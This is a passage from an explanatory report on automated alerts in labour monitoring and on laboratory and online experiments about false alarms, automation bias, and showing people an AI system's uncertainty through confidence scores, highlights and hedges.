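The alerts didn't bring a large improvement in care, though there were too few cases to rule out a moderate one. Brocklehurst and colleagues concluded that most of the preventable harm seemed to come from poor decisions after staff had recognised an abnormal tracing. This contradicted their expectation that much of the substandard care would come from failure to recognise such tracings. If they are right, a better alert wouldn't prevent most of the harm, because the midwife already knows that the tracing is bad, but nobody calls the obstetrician or the obstetrician waits.

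However, the panel later rated how well the software had interpreted the tracing in the same 71 cases, and considered its reading completely valid in only 24 (Steer, Kovar and colleagues, 2018, *Computerised analysis of intrapartum fetal heart rate patterns and adverse outcomes*). In 28 cases they gave it 6 or less out of 10, mainly for missing decelerations (15 cases), reduced variability (7) or contractions that came too often (5).

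So the software, which had matched the experts on old recordings, often read the tracing poorly in the labours where a warning mattered most. This weakens one argument that recognition wasn't the problem, because if the alerts didn't improve recognition in many of these cases, unchanged care doesn't show that better recognition would have been useless. Steer and colleagues nevertheless say that better recognition is "insufficient" to reduce substandard care. They may well be right, but their conclusion rests mostly on the panel's reading of the case notes, and less on the comparison between the two groups.

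The panel's judgements have weaknesses too. The reviewers knew that every baby had done badly, which makes a decision to wait look worse than it did at the time. According to the protocol, the notes also showed which group each woman had been in. And the panel didn't review labours that ended well, so nobody knows how often the same delays did no harm.

Both explanations are probably partly true. In some labours the software missed the problem, and in others staff knew about it but handled it badly. We can't tell from the trial how many cases were of each kind.

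### Whether staff learned from the alerts

The same midwives and doctors cared for women in both groups. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* calls the results questionable because staff who saw the software's alerts for some women may have become better at reading tracings for the rest. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew they were in a trial. Either effect would have improved care in the comparison group and hidden a benefit of the alerts.

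Brocklehurst and colleagues had foreseen the problem. The usual solution is to assign whole hospitals to one method or the other, but too few hospitals had the bedside system. The researchers also expected the software to be most useful to clinicians who were poor at recognising patterns and would not improve however much exposure they had.

Staff probably did learn something from the software, but this is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit. Care was substandard for 21 of the 36 babies in the comparison group's worst cases, which suggests that the software had not trained staff to a high standard. Better care would probably have changed the outcome in 38% of all 71 cases, which was also similar to what earlier research had found.

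Commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result either. Two of the investigators, the founder of the company that makes the software and one of its engineers, owned shares in the company and so stood to gain from a different result.

### What the comparison leaves out

Every woman in INFANT had a fetal monitor, so the trial measures what alerts add to a tracing that staff can already see. It does not test whether the monitor itself is better than listening.

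The similar caesarean rates in INFANT's two groups show that adding the alerts caused little or no further over-intervention. The researchers had also hoped that a computer's reassurance about normal tracings would reduce needless operations, but that hope was not met. The similar rates don't show that staff were operating only when they needed to. In the first Denver trial, caesareans rose sharply when staff could see the tracing. Staff in INFANT saw it in both groups, so any needless operations it prompted would have occurred in both. Nearly half of all births in INFANT were by caesarean, forceps or vacuum.

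There is one small sign that the alerts affected how doctors explained their decisions. Doctors gave fetal distress as a reason, alone or with slow progress, for operative births in 26.0% of cases with alerts and 25.1% without, a ratio of 1.04 (99% interval 1.00–1.08). The total number of operative births hardly differed. In the smaller pulse oximetry trial, the stated reasons also shifted much more than the total, but away from distress.

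The theory of combined detectors suggests that the alerts made so little difference because the software and the midwife were reading the same tracing, so an alert often repeated what she had already seen. An alert based on the same tracing is useful mainly when she has looked away or misread it, and least useful when the tracing itself is misleading.

INFANT's population also matters, because British and Irish hospitals don't monitor everyone continuously. By the protocol's estimate, about 60% of women in labour meet the criteria for it. In the United States nearly everyone has a monitor, including many women at low risk. A smaller share of alerts would presumably be correct there, which gives little reason to expect better results than INFANT's.

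### Other signals added to the monitor

Another approach is to give staff information that isn't in the heart-rate tracing. Software can use a scalp electrode to analyse the ST segment, a part of each heartbeat's electrical pattern that may change when the heart muscle is short of oxygen. Brocklehurst and colleagues cite an earlier British trial of computer support based on this signal, which found no difference in cord-blood acidity among 7,730 women. The protocol of a Dutch trial, *A randomised clinical trial on cardiotocography plus fetal blood sampling*, describes the earlier results on ST analysis as conflicting.

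After a review of the published studies, ACOG's 2025 guideline recommends against routine ST analysis. It rates the recommendation as strong and the evidence as high quality, the same ratings it gives its advice against routine oxygen.

Fetal pulse oximetry also failed to help in the larger of the two trials described earlier, even though the sensor measured oxygen directly instead of relying on the heart rate as an indirect sign. This suggests that overlap with the tracing was not the only problem with INFANT's alerts.

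Brocklehurst and colleagues mention the one encouraging trial of computer support, a Bulgarian trial of only 220 women that suggested less acidity in the cord blood. At the rate seen in INFANT, a trial of that size would include about two babies with marked acidity in total. Chance could easily produce such a result, unless the women were at much higher risk or the researchers used a much milder definition of acidity.

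### ACOG's advice on computer interpretation

ACOG strongly recommends against "primary reliance" on computers to interpret the tracing and manage labour, based on moderate-quality evidence. Under ACOG's definitions, a strong recommendation against something means that its harms and burdens clearly outweigh its benefits.

INFANT supports this only partly. It found no benefit, but little harm apart from some extra blood tests and unwelcome alarms. It also didn't test primary reliance, since staff were free to dismiss every alert and most births went much as they would have anyway.

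The panel's review gives a more direct reason for caution, because a midwife who relied mainly on the software would have had a poor reading of the tracing in 28 of the 71 worst cases. The mother's pulse also caused some red alerts, so a clinician who acted on every red alert would sometimes hurry the delivery of a baby whose heart the machine wasn't recording.

ACOG's wording doesn't rule out software as a second reader. In INFANT, which is the better guide to that use, the program made no measurable difference to mothers' or babies' health. Health-care costs up to the child's second birthday didn't differ significantly either, even before counting the price of the software.

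### Whether better software would do better

The software in INFANT applied rules written by experts. Newer programs learn from large numbers of recorded labours and may find patterns that no expert has described. The sensitivity and specificity of the AI program that ACOG cites measure only how accurately it reads recordings, and INFANT's software also had good results on recordings before the trial. A program's accuracy limits how much it can help, but the actual benefit also depends on what the staff already know and what they do next.

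In *Artificial intelligence and the future of fetal heart rate monitoring*, Frasch, Evans and Steer (2026) argue that INFANT tested an outdated idea, because its software only automated a way of recognising patterns that has barely changed since the 1970s. They propose using AI to analyse beat-to-beat changes in the heart rate that the eye can't see, which they say can reveal inflammation or a failing circulation long before the baby is in distress. They also want hospitals to adopt the Fetal Reserve Index, an eight-part score that includes the mother's age, her body mass index and the activity of the womb.

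All three have a stake in the argument. Evans helped develop the index, and the article presents the work on beat-to-beat changes as partly the authors' own. But Steer is criticising a trial he helped run, and he had seen its software's mistakes first-hand.

The case for using context is sound in principle. Brocklehurst and colleagues point out that INFANT's alerts took no account of how long labour had lasted, how fast it was progressing or whether the baby had passed meconium (its first stool) into the waters. The Plymouth group's original research tool had used the woman's clinical history and offered advice on managing the labour, so the trial version was in some ways more limited. *Risk factors for a serious adverse outcome in neonates*, a cohort study of vaginal births, cites a British inquiry which found that an abnormal heart-rate pattern is only one of the risk factors that matter.

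In the earlier example, where 1% of babies were acidaemic, a warning from the AI program meant a 3.5% chance of acidaemia. If a woman's other risks had already put her baby's chance at 3%, the same warning would mean a 10% chance. A score that separated two such cases would give staff a better reason to wait in one and act in the other. But midwives and doctors already take a fever or a long labour into account, so the score is useful only to the extent that it combines the facts better than they do.

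Frasch and colleagues also object that research has judged monitoring by how well it predicts the acidity of cord blood. They compare this to a fire alarm that sounds when the house is already burning. The objection doesn't apply to INFANT, whose main outcomes were death, illness and the child's later development.

Their best argument is that an early warning leaves time for gentle measures, such as moving the mother or reducing the oxytocin, which do so little harm that even a weak warning can justify them. But the evidence that such measures help the baby is limited, and INFANT's staff may already have been using them in response to yellow alerts, with no visible gain. The article reports no trial in which the index or the new analysis of heart-rate changes improved birth outcomes. A fair test would have to specify what staff should do at each score, because INFANT left that decision to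 staff, and its panel thought most of the preventable harm occurred at that step.

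## Laboratory experiments on people working with alarms

A laboratory experiment can show whether a false alert makes an overseer slower to respond to the next one, which INFANT couldn't show for midwives. The experimenter decides which trials contain a real problem and which alerts are false, and so can count every miss and every needless response without a panel to judge them afterwards. These experiments are less realistic, since the overseers are usually students who watch a simulated gauge for about an hour with a few dollars at stake.

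### What false alarms do to the silence between them

Joachim Meyer proposed the distinction between compliance and reliance after a simulated production task that he describes in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001). The students who took part partly adjusted to how accurate the warnings were, but they kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), he argued that compliance should depend only on how often alerts are right, and reliance only on how often there is really no problem when the alarm is silent. If an alarm often sounds for nothing but never misses a problem, its user has reason to doubt each alert but no reason to watch the process while the alarm is quiet.

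Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half the 80 trials, each 30 seconds long, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that were wrong in 40% of trials, either by sounding falsely or by staying silent. The experimenters told students which kind of error to expect.

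| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | none | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | none | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Failures with no alarm | 40 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| The same, after a true alarm | none | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

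Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students whose alarm was perfect. They still responded to 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, so they seem to have checked the gauge before responding. But they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no alarm. When an alarm missed some failures, students didn't respond more slowly to the alarms that did sound.

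Surprisingly, even before anything had happened in a trial, students with the false-alarm system tracked the target less accurately than students with the perfect one. They were apparently looking at the gauge, although their alarm never missed a failure. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

This alarm was very bad, though. It sounded in 72 of 80 trials and was right in 40 of them, so a failure was only slightly more likely when it sounded (56%) than across all trials (50%). The groups were also small, with eight students in each and one excluded. But an earlier drone-flight simulation, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues), supports the same conclusion. According to Dixon and colleagues, its eye-tracking data showed that people who got many false alarms spent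 more time looking at the gauges and less at their other tasks.

One possible reason is that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms do more to make the whole system look unreliable. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, made the two errors equally visible by telling participants after each answer whether they had been right. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, which represented a weapon in a scanned suitcase. Before each image, a red or green light showed whether the computer had detected a 3.

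The green light was right 90% of the time in both groups. Students used it when the red light was right 95% of the time, but showed no sign of relying on it when the red light was right only 75% of the time. Making the green light less accurate didn't change how they responded to the red one, so visibility alone can't explain the asymmetry. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, and may start checking for themselves as soon as they find any fault in the system.

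That checking was wasted effort in the gauge experiment, because the alarm never missed a problem. On a ward, where alarms do miss problems, a midwife who keeps looking at a quiet monitor may catch some of them, though this takes time from her other work. But distrusting a good signal can also hurt performance. In all four of Wiczorek's groups, the students with both the image and the light did worse than they would have by simply obeying the light.

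### Answering alarms at the rate they are true

Psychologists call the weakening of responses after false alarms the "cry wolf" effect, a term they associate with Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 work. The effect can set in abruptly as the share of true alarms falls. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that in a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, most people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

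In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), 138 students worked on a task while receiving alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered at roughly the rate at which they expected alarms to be true. The other 10% answered either all of the alarms or none. Making the alarms more urgent or the main task harder changed the response rates modestly. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reported the same finding for a wider readership.

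Rate matching does worse than a fixed rule whenever the alarms all look alike. Suppose 70 of 100 alarms are true, and a person gains two points for each correct decision and loses two for each wrong one. Answering every alarm gives 70 correct decisions and 30 wrong ones, for a score of 80. Someone who matches the rate also answers 70 alarms, but cannot tell which are true. On average, 49 of the answered alarms will be true and 9 of the 30 ignored alarms will be false, which gives 58 correct decisions, 42 wrong ones and a score of 32.

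The best response rate is always 100% or 0% because each alarm offers the same gamble. If answering one is worth it on average, so is answering the next. When only 10 alarms in 100 are true, ignoring them all scores best under the same payoffs, earning 160 points compared with 128 for answering 10% of them to match the share that are true.

Matching does much more harm when misses are serious. In the earlier case, a needed intervention does 50 times as much good as a needless one does harm. If 10% of 100 alarms are true, answering all of them gains 10 × 50 − 90, or 410 units. A person who matches that rate answers only ten alarms, of which one is true on average, and gains 41 units.

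Later evidence suggests that matching is less common than Bliss found. Manzey and colleagues had 56 students in Berlin do mental arithmetic while controlling the quality of containers in a simulated chemical plant. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, and the students could not check them. Students gained or lost two points, as in the example above. After a practice block, the experimenters told them exactly how often the alarm was right.

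When 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, 16 of the 21 students answered nearly all of them, which was the best policy. When half or fewer were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored at least nine alarms in ten, another 16 answered some, and three answered practically all. Most of those who answered some did not closely match their response rate to the share of true alarms either. They answered 20% of alarms in the group where 10% were true, and 66% in the group where 50% were true.

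Given the scoring, the students who ignored the alarms were behaving rationally. They also got more arithmetic done. So the cry wolf effect isn't always a mistake, and an observer who sees a nurse ignore an alarm can't tell whether she was wrong to ignore it without knowing what she would have given up by answering.

Manzey and colleagues ran three more experiments, with 256 participants in total, in which students could check an alarm against other data before deciding. Being able to check greatly reduced the cry wolf effect. The improvement was no smaller when checking took more work, but the workload from other tasks affected it. A midwife who can look at the tracing or feel the mother's pulse is more like these students than the ones who had to guess. Her partial response to alarms may be selective rather than random, in which case it isn't rate matching and the arithmetic above doesn't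 apply.

### Following an aid against the instruments

The experiments above concern alarms that people learned to distrust. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied the opposite problem, too much trust, in work for NASA in the late 1990s. In the main experiment in her report, *Automation*, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They tracked a target, watched four gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do.

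Skitka told these students that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid was sometimes wrong. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students made an error of omission if they failed to respond to an event the aid hadn't announced, and an error of commission if they followed an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce (41%), compared with 0.18 of the same six (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

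They still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 without the aid. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If the students' behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping once it was wrong on about a fifth of events. This estimate assumes that all errors are equally bad. An aid that is right about routine events but wrong about the few dangerous ones could do harm at a much lower error rate.

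The students followed wrong instructions even though they underestimated the aid, thinking it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so blind trust doesn't explain their errors well. Those who thought the aid made more mistakes committed fewer errors, but errors were more closely linked to the belief that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map. Students with the aid were no better at tracking than those without it, so they didn't obviously put the attention they saved to good use. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) likewise questions whether "over-reliance" adequately explains such errors.

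Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither a second person nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made a difference to either kind of error, and telling students that they must verify instructions didn't help significantly. Only teaching them about the two kinds of error beforehand worked. It cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omissions. People can check an instruction once they have been warned about it, but they have no cue to start checking when nobody announces an event.

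#### Accountability for what?

The evidence is mixed on whether people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, studied professional pilots in a simulator and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but that may be because careful pilots both feel more accountable and check more.

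In a 2000 follow-up, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held students accountable for different aspects of their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Accountability for tracking or speed didn't have this effect. A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students distinguish friends from enemies with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when the experimenters held them accountable.

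These results suggest that the effect of accountability depends on what it makes people pay attention to. If a hospital audits how quickly staff acknowledge alerts, staff may acknowledge them faster without making better decisions.

### Alarms with more than two levels

If people respond badly to alarms that are mostly false, one remedy is an alarm that shows how likely a problem is. Sorkin and two colleagues tested such graded alarms, called "likelihood alarm displays", in 1988 and found that the displays could help people divide their attention between monitoring and a tracking task.

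The running example from decision theory shows where the benefit comes from. Its device could have a lenient setting or a strict one. A graded alarm uses both, with a red alert when the evidence passes the strict cut-off and an amber alert when it passes only the lenient one. For 100,000 cases, 200 of them real:

| Signal | Number | Real problems | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1,116 | 118 | 10.6% |
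| Amber | 9,044 | 62 | 0.7% |
| Silence | 89,840 | 20 | 0.02% |

An overseer with time to check every alert gains little from the colours. If she has time for only 1,116 checks, of the same quality as before, she gains about 780 units by picking at random from alerts that all look the same, but 5,210 by checking the red ones.

A plain alarm at the strict setting would work as well for her. The graded alarm is better only if she can sometimes check amber alerts, for instance on a quiet night, or has a gentler response to them, such as turning the mother on her side. If she treats both colours alike or always ignores amber, the second level doesn't help her. It may do harm if false amber alerts make her doubt the red ones, as false red lights made Wiczorek's students doubt the green ones.

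INFANT's software already graded its alerts in three colours, and this was not enough to make them useful. The theory behind grading assumes that red alerts mark the problems more likely to be real, but many of INFANT's red alerts came from the monitor picking up the mother's pulse instead of the baby's.

### Too much response and too little from the same alarm

Staff are said both to overreact to alarms and to ignore them, and the experiments show that both can happen with one system. Skitka's students followed an aid's wrong instructions and missed events it did not announce, all in the same session. When Manzey's alarms were correct half the time or less, some students responded to nearly all of them and others to almost none.

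The action threshold also depends on the consequences of acting or waiting, which may differ for people on the same ward. A doctor deciding about a caesarean may think mainly of the one baby who could be harmed by waiting, and operate too readily, while for a nurse each alert is mostly an interruption.

The number of alerts matters even when the share that are true stays the same. If each check takes two minutes, three alerts an hour take up six minutes and twenty take up forty. At the higher rate, checking one patient means neglecting another, so a needless response does more harm and an alert must be more likely to be true to justify a response. A nurse may then reasonably leave an alert unchecked that she would have checked on a quieter shift. Lowering the alarm's cut-off to catch more problems could therefore lead to both more needless operations and slower responses at the bedside.

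### Students, points and frequent failures

The obvious weakness of these experiments is that things went wrong far more often than they do on a labour ward. Dixon's students faced a failure about once a minute, and Skitka's had 100 events to handle in 67 minutes. Even in Manzey's group with the fewest faults, about one container in 19 was defective, or about one every three minutes. In INFANT, about one labour in 140 ended in a poor outcome for the baby, so a midwife might go a year or more without seeing one.

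Researchers have to compress time to collect enough alarm errors to analyze. Dixon and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which pilots flew a drone and typically met only two or three alarm errors of one type. False alarms appeared to damage both compliance and reliance there too, but the statistical evidence was weak because there were so few errors. For that reason, they gave the students in their own experiment more than 30.

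It isn't clear which way this biases the results. A midwife may see hundreds of false alerts between real emergencies, which could produce a stronger cry wolf effect than any student has time to develop. But she can also call colleagues and check other evidence, and being able to check was enough to remove most of the effect in the laboratory. The stakes are also higher for her, because a baby could die, whereas the Berlin students were working for a bonus of at most €8.

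Feedback also differs between the laboratory and the workplace. Dixon's students saw the screen flash green or red after every trial, and Manzey's were told the alarm's accuracy in writing. After a caesarean for a worrying tracing, nobody finds out whether the baby would have been fine without the operation. Professionals may therefore have a much poorer idea of how often their alarms are right. Even Skitka's students, who could see the instruments, underestimated their aid's accuracy by 12 percentage points.

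Experience doesn't seem to make people immune to automation bias. Skitka reports that it persisted among professional pilots flying in pairs in a parallel NASA study. Laboratory experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to the general patterns professionals might show, such as responding more slowly after false alarms and missing events when an aid is silent. The percentages are much less transferable, because they depend on the payoffs, workload and error rate that the experimenter chose. A finding that students followed 65% of wrong instructions, for example, gives no basis for predicting that radiologists will do the same.

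## Experiments on showing people an AI system's uncertainty

The alarms in the laboratory experiments warned people about things such as a gauge or a chemical container, but many AI systems can also attach a warning to their own output. For example, a chatbot can open an answer with "I'm not sure", and a coding assistant can highlight the parts of a program most likely to be wrong. These warnings are uncertainty flags, like an indeterminate tracing, but designers can choose how precise they are and where they appear. Researchers have tested several versions by giving people the same AI answers with and without flags.

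### Four forms of flag

A confidence score is a number such as "85% confident". A program that sorts cases into categories gives each category a probability, and the score is the probability of the category it picks. A language model has no ready-made score for a whole answer, so developers often ask it to state one.

*MetaFaith* (2025) gives prompts for getting a model to express doubt in words, including one that asks it to review its answer and rephrase it to match its internal confidence. But readers may not interpret a phrase as the developer intended. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Few writers would expect the 16-percentage-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure". To link phrases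 to levels of confidence, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) had a model word the same answer in 50 ways, from high confidence to refusal, and had people annotate the results.

Highlights mark the doubtful parts of an output. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability based on the surrounding text. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) calculate a word's uncertainty by subtracting the geometric mean of its token probabilities from one. A word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has an uncertainty of 0.29. Words with higher uncertainty get a darker red background.

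The probability a language model assigns to its words measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the statement is true. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of naming a new variable in a computer program. Many names would work equally well, so each has a low probability even though none is a mistake.

The fourth form is abstention, in which the system gives no answer and hands the case to a person. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate step that assigns each case to either the machine or the person to decide alone. Muric and Minton's cut-offs on a program's confidence score are a simple version of this step.

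### What calibration means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the output is right. For example, if a system labels each answer either "90% confident" or "40% confident", then 90% of the answers in the first group and 40% of those in the second should be right.

| Label | Answers | Right, if calibrated | Right, if miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confident | 800 | 720 | 660 |
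| 40% confident | 200 | 80 | 140 |

A user who checks only the 200 low-confidence answers will come across 120 errors if the labels are calibrated, but only 60 if they are miscalibrated as in the last column. Even with calibrated labels, she will miss 80 errors among the answers marked 90%.

Calibration alone doesn't make a flag useful. If a system got 800 of 1,000 answers right and labelled every answer "80% confident", it would be perfectly calibrated, but the labels wouldn't help the user decide which answers to check.

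The confidence that real systems report often doesn't match their accuracy. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2017 finding that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models often remain overconfident when they are wrong.

Users also interpret confidence scores differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

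Explaining an AI system's uncertainty may not help much. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which such explanations changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. Explanations can even mislead people. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

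### Better-placed trust without better decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested calibrated confidence scores on 72 online workers. In each of 40 cases, participants used eight facts, such as age and occupation, to predict whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. They then chose between their own prediction and a program's. Half of the participants also saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the program was right about similar people. All participants gained five cents for a correct final answer and lost two for a wrong one.

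Participants who saw the program's confidence scores switched to its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see the scores trusted it about equally at every confidence level. With the scores, trust followed the program's actual reliability, as their designers had hoped, but final accuracy was no better than without them.

In a choice between two options, a calibrated confidence score never falls below 50%, because the program picks the more likely option. Even a score of 55% is therefore a reason to accept the program's prediction, unless the person has separate grounds for disagreeing. These participants had few such grounds, since they were less accurate than the program at every level of confidence. Overall, they were right 65% of the time on their own, and the program was right 75% of the time. They would have reached 75% by accepting every prediction,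 whether or not they saw a score. When the program's confidence score was very high, they usually agreed with its prediction already, so trusting it more changed few answers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores could improve decisions if the person knew something the program didn't. This fits the theory that a flag is useful only if it can change what an overseer does. To create such a situation, they hid the census subject's marital status from the program for half of the participants, and told those participants that the program lacked it. This made no significant difference to participants' trust or to the effect of the scores. But the test was weak, because marital status added little to the other seven facts. Without it, the program's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83%.

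In a more recent question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that the quality of the AI's explanation affected how people used its confidence score. So even the effect on trust may not carry over to other tasks.

### Whether flags lead people to real errors

The clearest evidence that they can comes from a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues of 30 professionals at a large technology company. Each completed three short Python tasks, starting from faulty code written by an AI model. One task had no highlights, one highlighted the least probable tokens, and one highlighted the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit. To identify the likely edits, the researchers first gave the same code to six other programmers and noted what at least four of them changed. Each method highlighted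 about 200 characters in total.

| | No highlights | Least probable code | Code likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit of 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | | 26% | 65% |
| Same tokens changed when not highlighted | | 23% | 47% |

Highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit led them to change more of the code that needed changing. They also finished significantly faster with these highlights than with highlights on improbable code, but the time saved compared with no highlights could be due to chance, as could the differences in tests passed. Highlighting improbable code had almost no effect on what programmers changed, and one said they ignored those highlights as "noise".

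This was close to a best case for highlights, because the researchers knew where other programmers had found faults in the same code. Nobody has that information for a new program. The researchers suggest training a general version on the edits that coding tools already record, but it would still miss mistakes that programmers tend to overlook.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested highlights and other flags on 192 people who had degrees but did not work in medicine. Participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four of them. One group saw the model's answers without flags, one saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, one saw coloured words, and one saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

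| | No flags | One score | Reasoning steps | Coloured words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Followed a link | 55.7% | no clear change | 31.8% | no clear change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no clear change | 24.7% | no clear change |

None of the flags improved accuracy or changed how long people took. Coloured words made people agree with the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, whereas a warning should make them agree less when it is wrong. Some participants said the colours guided their attention, but the colours evidently didn't help them catch enough errors to improve their accuracy.

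The flags may not have contained enough information to do better. The researchers deliberately didn't select them for quality, and they balanced high and low uncertainty across the questions. The model, GPT-4o mini, is also old. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people treat weak flags than about what good flags could achieve.

### Whether flags make people doubt correct answers

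Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured how hedges affected 404 online workers, again with eight medical questions and an AI that was right on four. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems"). A third group saw the AI's answers without hedges, and a fourth had no AI and could only use other sources.

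| | No AI | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |

First-person hedges significantly improved people's accuracy. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people were no more accurate than those who had no AI, and they took longer.

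The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. With only eight questions, participants had little chance to notice this. The hedges seem to have helped by making people warier of a source that was wrong half the time.

That wariness also led people to reject some correct answers. A first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. With impersonal hedges, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and rose from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong.

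If people always reacted this way, first-person hedges would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 26% of the hedged answers were wrong. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 43%. If an AI that was right 90% of the time hedged at random, first-person hedges would therefore lower accuracy by about two percentage points on the hedged answers. Hedges that appeared mostly on wrong answers would do much better. These thresholds are rough because they rest on an exploratory analysis of small differences.

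In a much larger experiment, Warren and colleagues also found that indicating a chatbot's confidence affected people's ratings of right and wrong answers similarly. They showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer, which was about caring for a plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. People shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. This difference was about as large as the difference between ratings of right and wrong answers. The effect was small, though, and participants only gave opinions and did not have to make a decision.

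Other studies have found similar results. Warren and colleagues cite one in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced reliance on wrong answers but also made people reject correct ones more often. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes another in which hedging reduced acceptance of the AI's answers without improving accuracy. It also reports Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that an AI's observed accuracy affects people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence does. People who can see how their AI's past answers turned out may therefore be less swayed by a misplaced flag.

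### Whether people stop checking what has no flag

One programming task in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues seems to show this danger. The AI's code for converting a number to base 7 added a stray zero to every result, and the highlights based on likely edits marked that zero. Deleting it was enough to pass all the automatic tests, but the program still failed in one special case because a piece of code was missing, and highlights can only mark code that is already there.

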